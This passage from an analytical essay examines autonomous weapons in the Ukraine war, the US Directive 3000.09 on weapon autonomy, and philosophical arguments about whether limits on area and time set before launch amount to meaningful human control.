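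However, the drone's lock can move to a different object. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that the basic Molniya follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without recognising what it is. Suppose the operator marks an army lorry, the link drops, and the lorry passes behind trees just as a bus comes out. If the drone then follows the bus, the software has in effect selected a new target.

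### How common these drones are

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the real number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. This was a target, not the number Ukraine received.

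Later reports suggest that final guidance became common. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that Ukraine began using drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres on a large scale in late 2025, and that these drones home in on targets semi-autonomously. CSIS found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions. It cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, an older and far more expensive loitering munition.

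Nobody has published a comparable count for area search. In the first half of 2025, researchers still doubted that any drone in the war could operate without a person. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, found that drones with machine learning still generally needed a person to identify the target. CSIS had reached much the same conclusion about Ukraine in March. By 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

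### The V2U

That drone was the V2U, a small Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described it publicly on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said it would be a significant step in Russian drone development if the Ukrainian reports were true. Ukraine has good access to the wreckage, but it also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless.

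According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have reached them at least some of the time. Those intercepted in October and November had no external communication equipment, but did have a computer able to run image-recognition software. CSIS reports that the drone uses this software to search for and select targets.

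In the most alarming episode, in May 2025, it is unclear whether the drones chose their own targets. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together, and it treats this as evidence that they selected the targets themselves. But V2Us still had modems at that point, before the June and July interceptions, so an operator might have redirected them. Outside observers could also only infer the original plan.

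If CSIS is right about the episode, it raises a problem that better limits cannot solve, because a limit on area protects nobody outside it if the weapon can leave. The commander behind the ridge assumed that her munition would stay in its rectangle or crash. A commander whose drones may abandon the planned mission when they detect something more promising has no firm box, and knowing the planned area gives her little idea of where they will strike.

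There is also little evidence of how often Russia uses the V2U. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites a post of 16 May 2025 in which a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Serhii "Flash" estimated 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front. At that rate, Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 a month. The drones still had modems at the time, so the estimate is not a count of unsupervised attacks.

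### Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia

The earliest claim of an area search that killed people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to any operator attacked Russian positions around mid-2024. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

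Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Those hits may account for three of the ten drones. Operators who inspect the area afterwards can identify a body or a burnt vehicle, but they cannot tell whether a soldier had his hands up when the drone reached him.

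The Russian case is better documented. On 3 July 2026, Flash said that Russia had started using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the front (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Three days later a drone dived towards a petrol station there, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three civilians, the youngest a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the investigation by *The New York Times*, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

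Investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software then selected the exact target. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, they did not rely on the missing antennas alone, because a drone with no antenna might be following a programmed route. They also read an unencrypted computer module containing pictures of the terrain and code that, in the experts' view, showed developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Bondar said that, if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. CSIS had already linked civilian casualties to the V2U, but with less evidence about a particular attack.

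The box in Zaporizhzhia covered only one petrol station and, apparently, a few kinds of object. Three civilians still died, because the people who set the limits put them around a place where civilians buy fuel. Keeping the area small does not make it lawful to attack what is inside. A supervisor with a video feed might have seen people and waited. But whoever chose a petrol station in a city could have expected civilians to be there, so it is doubtful that seeing them on video would have led the same people to call the drone off.

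The jamming argument is also weak here. Propane tanks do not move, so planners could have selected one before launch. Jamming might have made the tank harder to reach, but Zhluktenko says some drones already navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Such a drone can navigate without a radio link and still attack only an object that a person chose.

Investigators could reconstruct the attack partly because the module was unencrypted. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with no link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt their drone software so that Russia cannot copy it. That encryption would also prevent an outside investigator from reading the target profile after a bad strike.

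### Official rules and private doubts

Ukraine's official position is that people decide whom to attack. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield largely keeps a person in the loop. But UNITED24 Media also says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the scope of the ministry's rules is unclear.

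A duty to verify targets in the final stages is hard to meet with target lock, because the radio link tends to fail in those stages. Small Wars Journal describes the Ukrainian rule more strictly, as a ban on AI in the last phase of interception. That reading is hard to reconcile with the ministry's praise for the LITAVR, a drone that the ministry says identifies its target and guides itself to impact. The rules make more sense if a person must verify the target before the drone takes over.

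Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His criticism applies more to software that proposes targets than to an operator who finds a tank on the screen and marks it himself. Hoskins also accepts that a country whose existence is threatened will use whatever means it has.

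Some Ukrainian commanders are uneasy about these weapons. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told *The Daily Telegraph* that "humanity is losing control", according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, compared the future to the film *Terminator*. Makers tend to regard more autonomy as desirable or unavoidable. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's small attack drones "by a factor of 100", and LB.ua ran an interview with his company's communications director under a headline saying that the development can no longer be stopped.

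### Areas declared free of civilians

An unsupervised search seems most promising on a strip of front that all civilians have left. If only enemy soldiers and their vehicles remain, a drone that attacks everything it detects would make no errors of distinction. An army could order an evacuation and then declare the area a kill box, where it presumes anyone is a lawful target.

Declaring a danger zone is the weak point, because civilians may still enter it. In *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell 2025), a US Army colonel recounts how Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone in February 1915 and began to sink merchant ships without warning. Ships full of civilians still sailed through the zone, and in May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 civilians. The commander of an unsupervised drone cannot even look at the target before the attack, as the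 submarine's captain could through his periscope.

People also stay in front-line towns after an evacuation order, often because they are old or ill or have nowhere to go. They are still civilians. A commander may know that a few hundred people remain without knowing which cellars they live in or when they go out for water. Even a small number of residents makes it wrong to treat the area as empty when launching a drone that attacks people or vehicles.

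Surrender is harder still, since the law protects a soldier who clearly gives up even in an area with no civilians. CSIS opens its study of Ukraine by quoting a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A drone's camera may be the only way for a soldier in his position to show an enemy that he is giving up, and if the drone sends no video, nobody sees him. With target lock, the video is missing for about a minute at most, but in an area search it is missing for the whole flight.

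The attacker's own troops are also at risk, because both armies use vehicles of the same Soviet designs and positions may change hands during the flight. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, said in December 2026 that automatic target recognition still produced a significant number of errors, but he expects Russia to add AI to more of its long-range weapons in 2027.

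These objections do not rule out every attack. Striking a column of armoured vehicles that a scout saw ten minutes earlier on a road deep in enemy territory raises fewer doubts than searching for people in a half-empty town. Bell would permit limited autonomous responses when communications fail, but only under strict conditions set beforehand. He also lists the ability to intervene as part of meaningful human control, so his exception allows less control than his own standard requires.

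### Fibre-optic drones

An operator can keep control of a drone under jamming if the drone unwinds a thin fibre-optic cable behind it. The cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* reports that Ukrainian forces use such cables to guide one-way attack drones. As long as the cable holds, the operator can watch the target and turn the drone aside until just before impact. This allows better supervision than target lock, and it means that jamming does not always force an army to let drones attack alone.

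CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The cable can also snag or break, and each one-way flight uses one up. Longer routes need longer, heavier cables. The Molniya-2 flies up to 80 kilometres and a petrol-powered V2U more than 100. CSIS presents software guidance in the final stage of flight as a way to resist jamming without giving up range or payload.

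The claim that there is no alternative therefore depends on the target.

| Target | Ways to keep a person's choice of target under jamming | Need for area search |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle near the front | Fibre-optic cable, or target lock if the radio works long enough to mark it | Weak |
| A fixed object far behind the front | Selection before launch, with navigation that needs no link | Weak |
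| A moving vehicle far behind the front | Satellite link followed by target lock | Strong only if the satellite link fails before anyone can mark the vehicle |

The military case for boxed autonomy in this war rests on the last row. An army wants to hit supply lorries a hundred kilometres away, does not know where they will be, and cannot rely on a connection when the drone arrives. Even at that range, operators can sometimes stay in contact through a satellite terminal, like the Hornet's, and leave only the final dive to the software.

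Fibre does not ease the shortage of people, because an operator still has to guide each drone. Target lock also requires this until the operator marks the target. An army that wants one soldier to launch fifty drones would find these methods too slow even if nobody jammed its signals. It may have good reasons for wanting that, but it could not then say that the enemy had made supervision impossible.

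## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

An army that expects to lose contact with its weapons has to decide beforehand what they may do alone. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a policy for such decisions, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not ban unsupervised weapons, but it relies heavily on limits set before launch, because it requires every autonomous weapon to stay within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions.

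The department issued a new version in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called it the first major update since the original, which he had helped to write. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review of the directive every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or curtail commanders' judgment. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be in force.

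### What the 2023 text requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously", an arrangement close to boxed autonomy.

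The weapon must also complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. For the munition behind the ridge, the commander expresses these intentions as a rectangle and a forty-minute limit, and the crash ends the engagement. A drone that left its planned mission to attack vehicles elsewhere, as seven Russian V2Us apparently did in May 2025, would violate this clause.

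The clause restricts the weapon much more than the commander. It sets no maximum duration or area, whereas the 1907 rule on drifting mines sets a one-hour limit. If a commander intends a nine-hour search of 5,000 square kilometres, a weapon that stays within those limits complies with the clause.

Before a weapon enters service, engineers have to test it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. They must test it again after software changes. Such tests can estimate how often a weapon attacks an object that wrongly fits its target profile, but not how many of those objects will be in the area on a given day.

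The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the weapon's status, and provide procedures for switching functions on and off. One suggested way to do this is to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. The Patriot officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 did not have that information.

The current directive is less specific about lost communications than the old one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not start choosing their own targets when the link failed. The 2023 version has no separate clause on this. It lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended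 attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This expressly does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking, so a lost link does not by itself oblige a weapon to stop.

Removing the old clause may have changed little in practice. A weapon designed to choose new targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from senior officials.

### Senior review and the exemptions

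The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures can require a new review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research.

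The deputy secretary may waive the review for urgent military need, but the general design and testing rules still apply. Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver.

Supervised defences are exempt if they fire only at materiel (equipment rather than people) to protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship from attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle. Their operators must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Phalanx and Patriot fit this description. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles from materiel targets. It does not cover supervised weapons that select people as targets. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel are exempt too.

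Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, also avoid the review. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The same munition could therefore be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another. If a scout had found a tank formation behind the ridge, and the commander timed the launch so that probably nothing else would be in view when the camera switched on, the munition could count as semi-autonomous. If she sent it to look for any tank in the rectangle, it would be autonomous. She couldn't call it back in either case. The classification depends mainly on whether a person chose the target, and the ability to intervene matters mostly for the defensive exemptions.

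The table applies these definitions to weapons described earlier, as if American forces were acquiring them.

| Weapon and intended use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with target lock, attacking a lorry its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship from missiles | Supervised | Exempt |
| Harop, used only on targets an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
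| Harop, with its autonomous mode also in use | Both | Required |
| Harpy, searching for any matching radar | Unsupervised | Required |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | None |

The two Harop rows differ only in what the user intends. Just Security reports that some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous use, but that safeguard is an order, which is easier to change in wartime than hardware.

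### Why "judgment" and not "control"

American officials have long avoided the phrase "human control", including in Geneva. One reason is that a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment, for example by approving a computer's targets at a glance. A commander who spends two days studying a valley before releasing an unsupervised munition may exercise far more judgment than that operator.

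The United States also holds that autonomy can carry out a commander's intention more exactly than manual direction. Ukraine's experience with target lock supports this where a person has already chosen the target. An operator who loses his video in the last kilometre may miss the lorry he chose, when the software would have hit it. The argument is weaker for an area search, because even software that applies the target profile exactly may attack objects that fit the profile but that the commander did not intend to hit.

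The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives another reason: a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in constant manual mode and slow their response to fast threats. That would be a serious drawback, but few advocates of human control ask for constant manual steering. Even Sharkey, whose standard is among the strictest, accepts a program that lists targets for a person to choose from.

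### Could an unsupervised weapon in a tight box pass?

A munition like the one behind the ridge would need both senior reviews, even if the US Army sought approval to use it only for ten-minute searches of small areas that a drone had just photographed. It has no link, so the exemptions for supervised defences don't apply, and it searches for a class of target, so it is not semi-autonomous.

Before development, the reviewers check that people can exercise appropriate judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. The commander exercises this judgment when she studies the photographs and sets the limits. The clause does not require a second judgment just before the strike. According to the Lieber Institute article, the directive requires operators to be able to intervene and override, but the directive's definitions do not support this for every weapon. They describe supervised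 weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, which implies that others may have no supervisor.

The munition cannot request input from an operator, but the directive's requirement on time and area allows it to end the engagement instead, which it does by crashing. A failure mode responds only to faults that the weapon detects, so the Army would have to test the munition against jamming that shifts its position estimate without the weapon detecting it.

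**Risks to non-targets.** The reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The tight box helps most with this requirement, because reviewers could approve the munition for empty desert but refuse it for a valley with villages. Moving it later from the desert to the valley could require a new review.

A Harop that needs its link to receive an operator's decision could fail if the link is jammed. A munition designed without a link cannot fail this way. The Army could therefore satisfy part of the directive's clause on failures by leaving out the equipment that makes supervision possible, though it would still have to deal with errors in recognition and navigation.

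**Feedback and deactivation.** The interface clause is harder to satisfy because it calls for feedback on the weapon's status and a way to deactivate its functions. The munition meets this requirement if a clear display and an off switch on the launcher are enough, but not if feedback and deactivation must be available throughout the flight. The directive does not specify which it requires, but only its definition of supervised weapons requires that operators be able to end an engagement, which favours the lenient reading.

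One of the AI principles in the directive requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the strongest obstacle in the text to boxed autonomy, because a strict reader could apply it to a munition in the air. A lenient reader could answer that the principle is met if the munition can deactivate itself, or if the department can withdraw the whole type from service. The principle covers only AI capabilities, so it might not apply to a Harpy-like weapon that compares radio signals with a stored list.

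**Monitoring and correction.** Before the weapon enters service, the reviewers must see a plan for monitoring changes in its operating environment and use, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. These duties seem to apply to the weapon type over its service life, not to each flight. They are still hard to meet for a munition that sends back no data and destroys itself, because engineers may never learn that it hit the wrong target. The Army could send a reconnaissance drone after each strike to check what was hit.

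In the legal review, Department lawyers must conclude that the weapon is consistent with the law of war. They could probably accept very short searches in places where the commander's information stays valid, given the feasibility argument about calling off attacks.

The munition could therefore be approved if the reviewers read the deactivation clauses leniently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It is not publicly known whether any unsupervised weapon has passed the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which systems had gone through it. Congress has since required an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029.

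The next version of the directive could be stricter or looser. Trump's order requires it to be consistent with a policy that military AI be "controllable", which the order defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition would exclude boxed autonomy if it were applied to each flight. But the order is mainly about adopting AI faster, and officials could decide that correcting a weapon between missions is enough.

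The department's other statements differ on human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that anticipates a possible need for "completely autonomous systems", and a Pentagon official who said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's assurance goes beyond the written rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that department policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revised directive does not use it either.

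### A standard without a minimum

Critics object that a weapon can hardly fail a requirement for "appropriate" judgment if nobody has said how much judgment is appropriate. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes the lack of a clear definition. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the dangers and notes that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

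The government answered the point about "appropriate" in a 2018 paper, which said correctly that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. A commander should deliberate before using a loitering munition over a city, but there is no time for that when a ship's gun has to stop a missile three seconds away. However, this answers only a demand for one uniform level. A rule could set different minimums for different uses, and the directive already does this by exempting defensive weapons from review only if humans supervise them. It sets no comparable minimum for an unsupervised search, such as how recent the commander's information must be. The Lieber Institute article, though favorable to the American position, recommends tiered control requirements for high-risk functions.

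That article also cites Israel's use of Lavender, software that proposed people as targets in Gaza, where operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each. It treats this as a warning that flexible judgment can become nominal under pressure. A minimum standard that required only human approval would not have solved the problem, because a person did approve each target. A useful minimum would also have to cover the time and information that person has.

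Critics also object that the department reviews itself. The reviewers are senior enough to reject a programme, and lawyers and testing officials advise them, but they all belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the 2026 order keeps accountability within the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators.

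Some evidence suggests that internal rules have a limited effect. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The survey covered guidelines from a 2021 memo and included projects that were not weapons, some at an early stage, so it does not test the senior review. But the directive depends on similar monitoring, and Liang reports a proposed two-thirds cut to the budget of the department's independent testing office.

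The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, which is its own policy, and this affected its dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The directive could not settle the disagreement because it permits such weapons after review and is not a statute.

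Congress could write the standard into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and supply adequate monitoring data. Read literally, these conditions would rule out the munition behind the ridge and any American equivalent of the Harpy, however small the box. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang judged that summer that final passage of the Senate's language was uncertain.

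## The argument that limits set before launch are control

The Senate committee's draft would require that people be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, whereas the Pentagon's directive can accept a commander's judgement before launch. Philosophers disagree about the same choice. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends judgement before launch. He holds that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can see what it is doing or stop it. His argument has four steps:

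1. Some versions of meaningful human control require a person to take part in every individual attack or watch over it. No unsupervised weapon can meet that requirement, so these versions amount to a ban.
2. Before launch, people choose the weapon's hardware, its area, its time limit and its target profile. These choices tie whatever it attacks to a human decision.
3. If the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do within those limits, it extends the user's will and does not replace it.
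4. A weapon that extends its user's will is under that user's meaningful control, whether or not anyone can reach it after launch.

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both ask for control over individual attacks. Wood calls these strict standards "bans in disguise". He objects that they would also prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps any bomb that splits into several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack.

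The charge fits Sharkey's standard, which requires a commander to be aware of the target area at the time of each attack. It fits Article 36 less well, because Roff and Moyes left open how far a controller may be from the act, and Wood himself notes that an "attack" in law can include many strikes. Human Rights Watch openly calls for a ban, so it hardly disguises its aim. A standard is not wrong because some weapons fail it, just as a rule that cars must have brakes is not wrong because it bans cars without them. Wood's point does show that critics have to explain why oversight must be live. If they make live oversight part of the meaning of control, unsupervised weapons fail by definition.

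Wood illustrates how limits work with an imagined anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks may still be in the field. The user can also require all the sensors to agree before it attacks, or switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground muffles a tank. Hardware sets limits too, because a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon follows them. Wood argues that people must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop.

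Wood defends some unsupervised weapons but excludes those that go on learning in the field. He expects responsible users to set narrow limits on area and time, and he thinks precautions will probably have to increase with the distance and delay between launch and strike. His argument therefore supports a ten-minute search of a valley much more strongly than a Harpy that circles for nine hours.

### Extending the will and offloading it

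Wood's main example is the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72°F, and it runs the heating and air conditioning without him. He still controls the temperature, because the changes follow from his setting. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition that makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, but the thermostat cannot take that into account. Wood thinks he would have controlled the temperature and failed in his duty to the colleague, perhaps through forgetfulness, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning.

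Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users have decided, from "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the deciding. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. An analyst sees the recommendation before forming a view, may trust the software more than his own judgment, and ends up approving what it proposes. According to Wood, a person in this position makes every decision to strike but controls very little. The user of an unsupervised weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launch, because there will be no later chance. A weapon that nobody can stop may therefore be under firmer human control than one whose every strike a person approves.

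The evidence on automation bias gives this reversal some support. But the distinction depends more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep target-recommending software from replacing its user's judgement. Likewise, a commander who lets planning software draw her rectangle, or who copies yesterday's limits without looking at a map, has offloaded her judgement before launch. She has a reason to think hard because she will get no second chance, but that does not guarantee that she will.

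The thermostat example also depends on the visit being foreseeable. If the colleague instead turns up unannounced at noon, Wood has made no mistake. The temperature still results from his setting, but most people would rightly say that he has no control over it until tomorrow, because he cannot change it before then. Civilians who enter the box after launch are like this unannounced visitor.

Wood is not entirely consistent about how much the user must know. He writes that launching a weapon does not give the user control unless the user is competent and can foresee the likely results. But he also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it negligently and criminally. That person cannot foresee where the bullets will land. If this counts as meaningful control, so does almost any use of a weapon, and the standard is little help in deciding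 which uses to accept. The version of his view that requires competence and foresight is better, because it explains why it helps to have a tight box, where the user can foresee more of what will happen.

Wood assumes that the states and companies involved act in good faith and try to obey the law. He says that if we assumed bad faith, no rule would matter. His assumption is reasonable for his main claim, that people *can* control an unsupervised weapon, but less reasonable for deciding whether states should allow such weapons. Many people who respect the law are also hurried, overconfident or under pressure from superiors, and rules do affect them, as speed limits affect drivers. A commander in a hurry can easily set limits that are too generous. Wood adds that he is not arguing for the use of these weapons, which other moral or legal principles may rule out.

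### Control in the software, the plan and the directive

McFarland reaches a similar conclusion by considering the weapon's software. In a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the organisation's policy, he argues that autonomous control is a form of human control because people write the instructions a weapon follows, including when it should attack and how it should respond to changes. In his view, an army that picks an autonomous weapon replaces a decision someone makes during the attack with a process someone defined earlier, rather than handing a human decision to a machine.

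This is true of any programmed weapon, even one with no limits on area or time, so human control in this sense does not separate a good box from no box. McFarland uses the word "meaningful" to make that distinction. For him, meaningful control consists of whatever human and technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, and these may or may not include a person who watches. He also keeps control separate from objections about human dignity. He suggests that people persuaded by those objections should require human involvement for its own sake and not call it control.

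It also matters which human is in control. The programmer who defined how the munition recognises a tank never saw the valley behind the ridge, and the commander who studied it probably cannot read the code. The 2025 Just Security article *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats this division as normal and describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators over a weapon's whole life. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide it, observe it and end engagements. Because operators tire, defer to machines and cannot keep up with them, a commander's limits may do more good than an operator's last-minute intervention.

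That claim is plausible, but it supports boxed autonomy less than it seems to. The article describes observing and terminating as functions unique to operators, which makes operators the final safeguard, though not the only one. Under boxed autonomy, nobody performs those functions after launch. Better training data and a better plan can reduce the need for them, but a developer cannot notice a bus that arrives years after the software is finished.

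The Netherlands made control through planning an official position. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the government's advisory bodies on foreign affairs (AIV) and international law (CAVV), distinguishes a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and attacks a target, from a "wider loop", in which people set objectives, choose weapons, assess the risk to civilians and decide to launch. On this view, a weapon may operate with nobody in the narrow loop as long as people remain in the wider one. The Dutch government adopted this view. It also adopted the report's working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that a person can no longer stop after launch, so its position is specifically about boxed autonomy.

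The advisers' main argument is that people have fought without a live view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to redirect or abort a projectile in flight. This is a good reply to the claim that control has always required the ability to intervene, but like the comparison with artillery shells, it is weaker when a weapon searches for a long time.

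AIV and CAVV say the human decision to launch in the wider loop must be informed and conscious, though critics often describe the loop as if any decision to launch would satisfy it. The commander has to know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors and whether civilians are in the area, and she needs more detailed information than she would for an ordinary weapon. Control is stronger when the task is narrow, the surroundings change little and the weapon operates briefly, and it is lost once people can no longer predict how the weapon will behave. The advisers also want someone to check the results of each attack and report back to a command centre.

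Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, had called for a moratorium on such weapons in 2013. According to the advisers, even he thought that assessing necessity and proportionality beforehand, for a clearly defined area and a limited time, might be a useful interpretation of meaningful human control. But members of the Dutch GroenLinks party told their government that it was wrong to support weapons with control only "in the wider loop". After AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) updated the advice, the Dutch government said there was still no consensus on what meaningful human control means.

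#### Directives written in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers the most practical proposal for turning a decision made before launch into something like command. Her "advance control directive" is meant for autonomous systems that will be out of contact, or that work too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. She models it on the advance care directives that patients have been able to write since the 1970s, which tell doctors which treatments to withhold, such as tube feeding near the end of life, if the patient can no longer decide.

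A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that people could examine the system's behaviour at a human pace. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it may work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for later review. Devitt wants planners to consider failures to act as well as wrongful acts, for example whether an unmanned vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians should help them and reveal its position.

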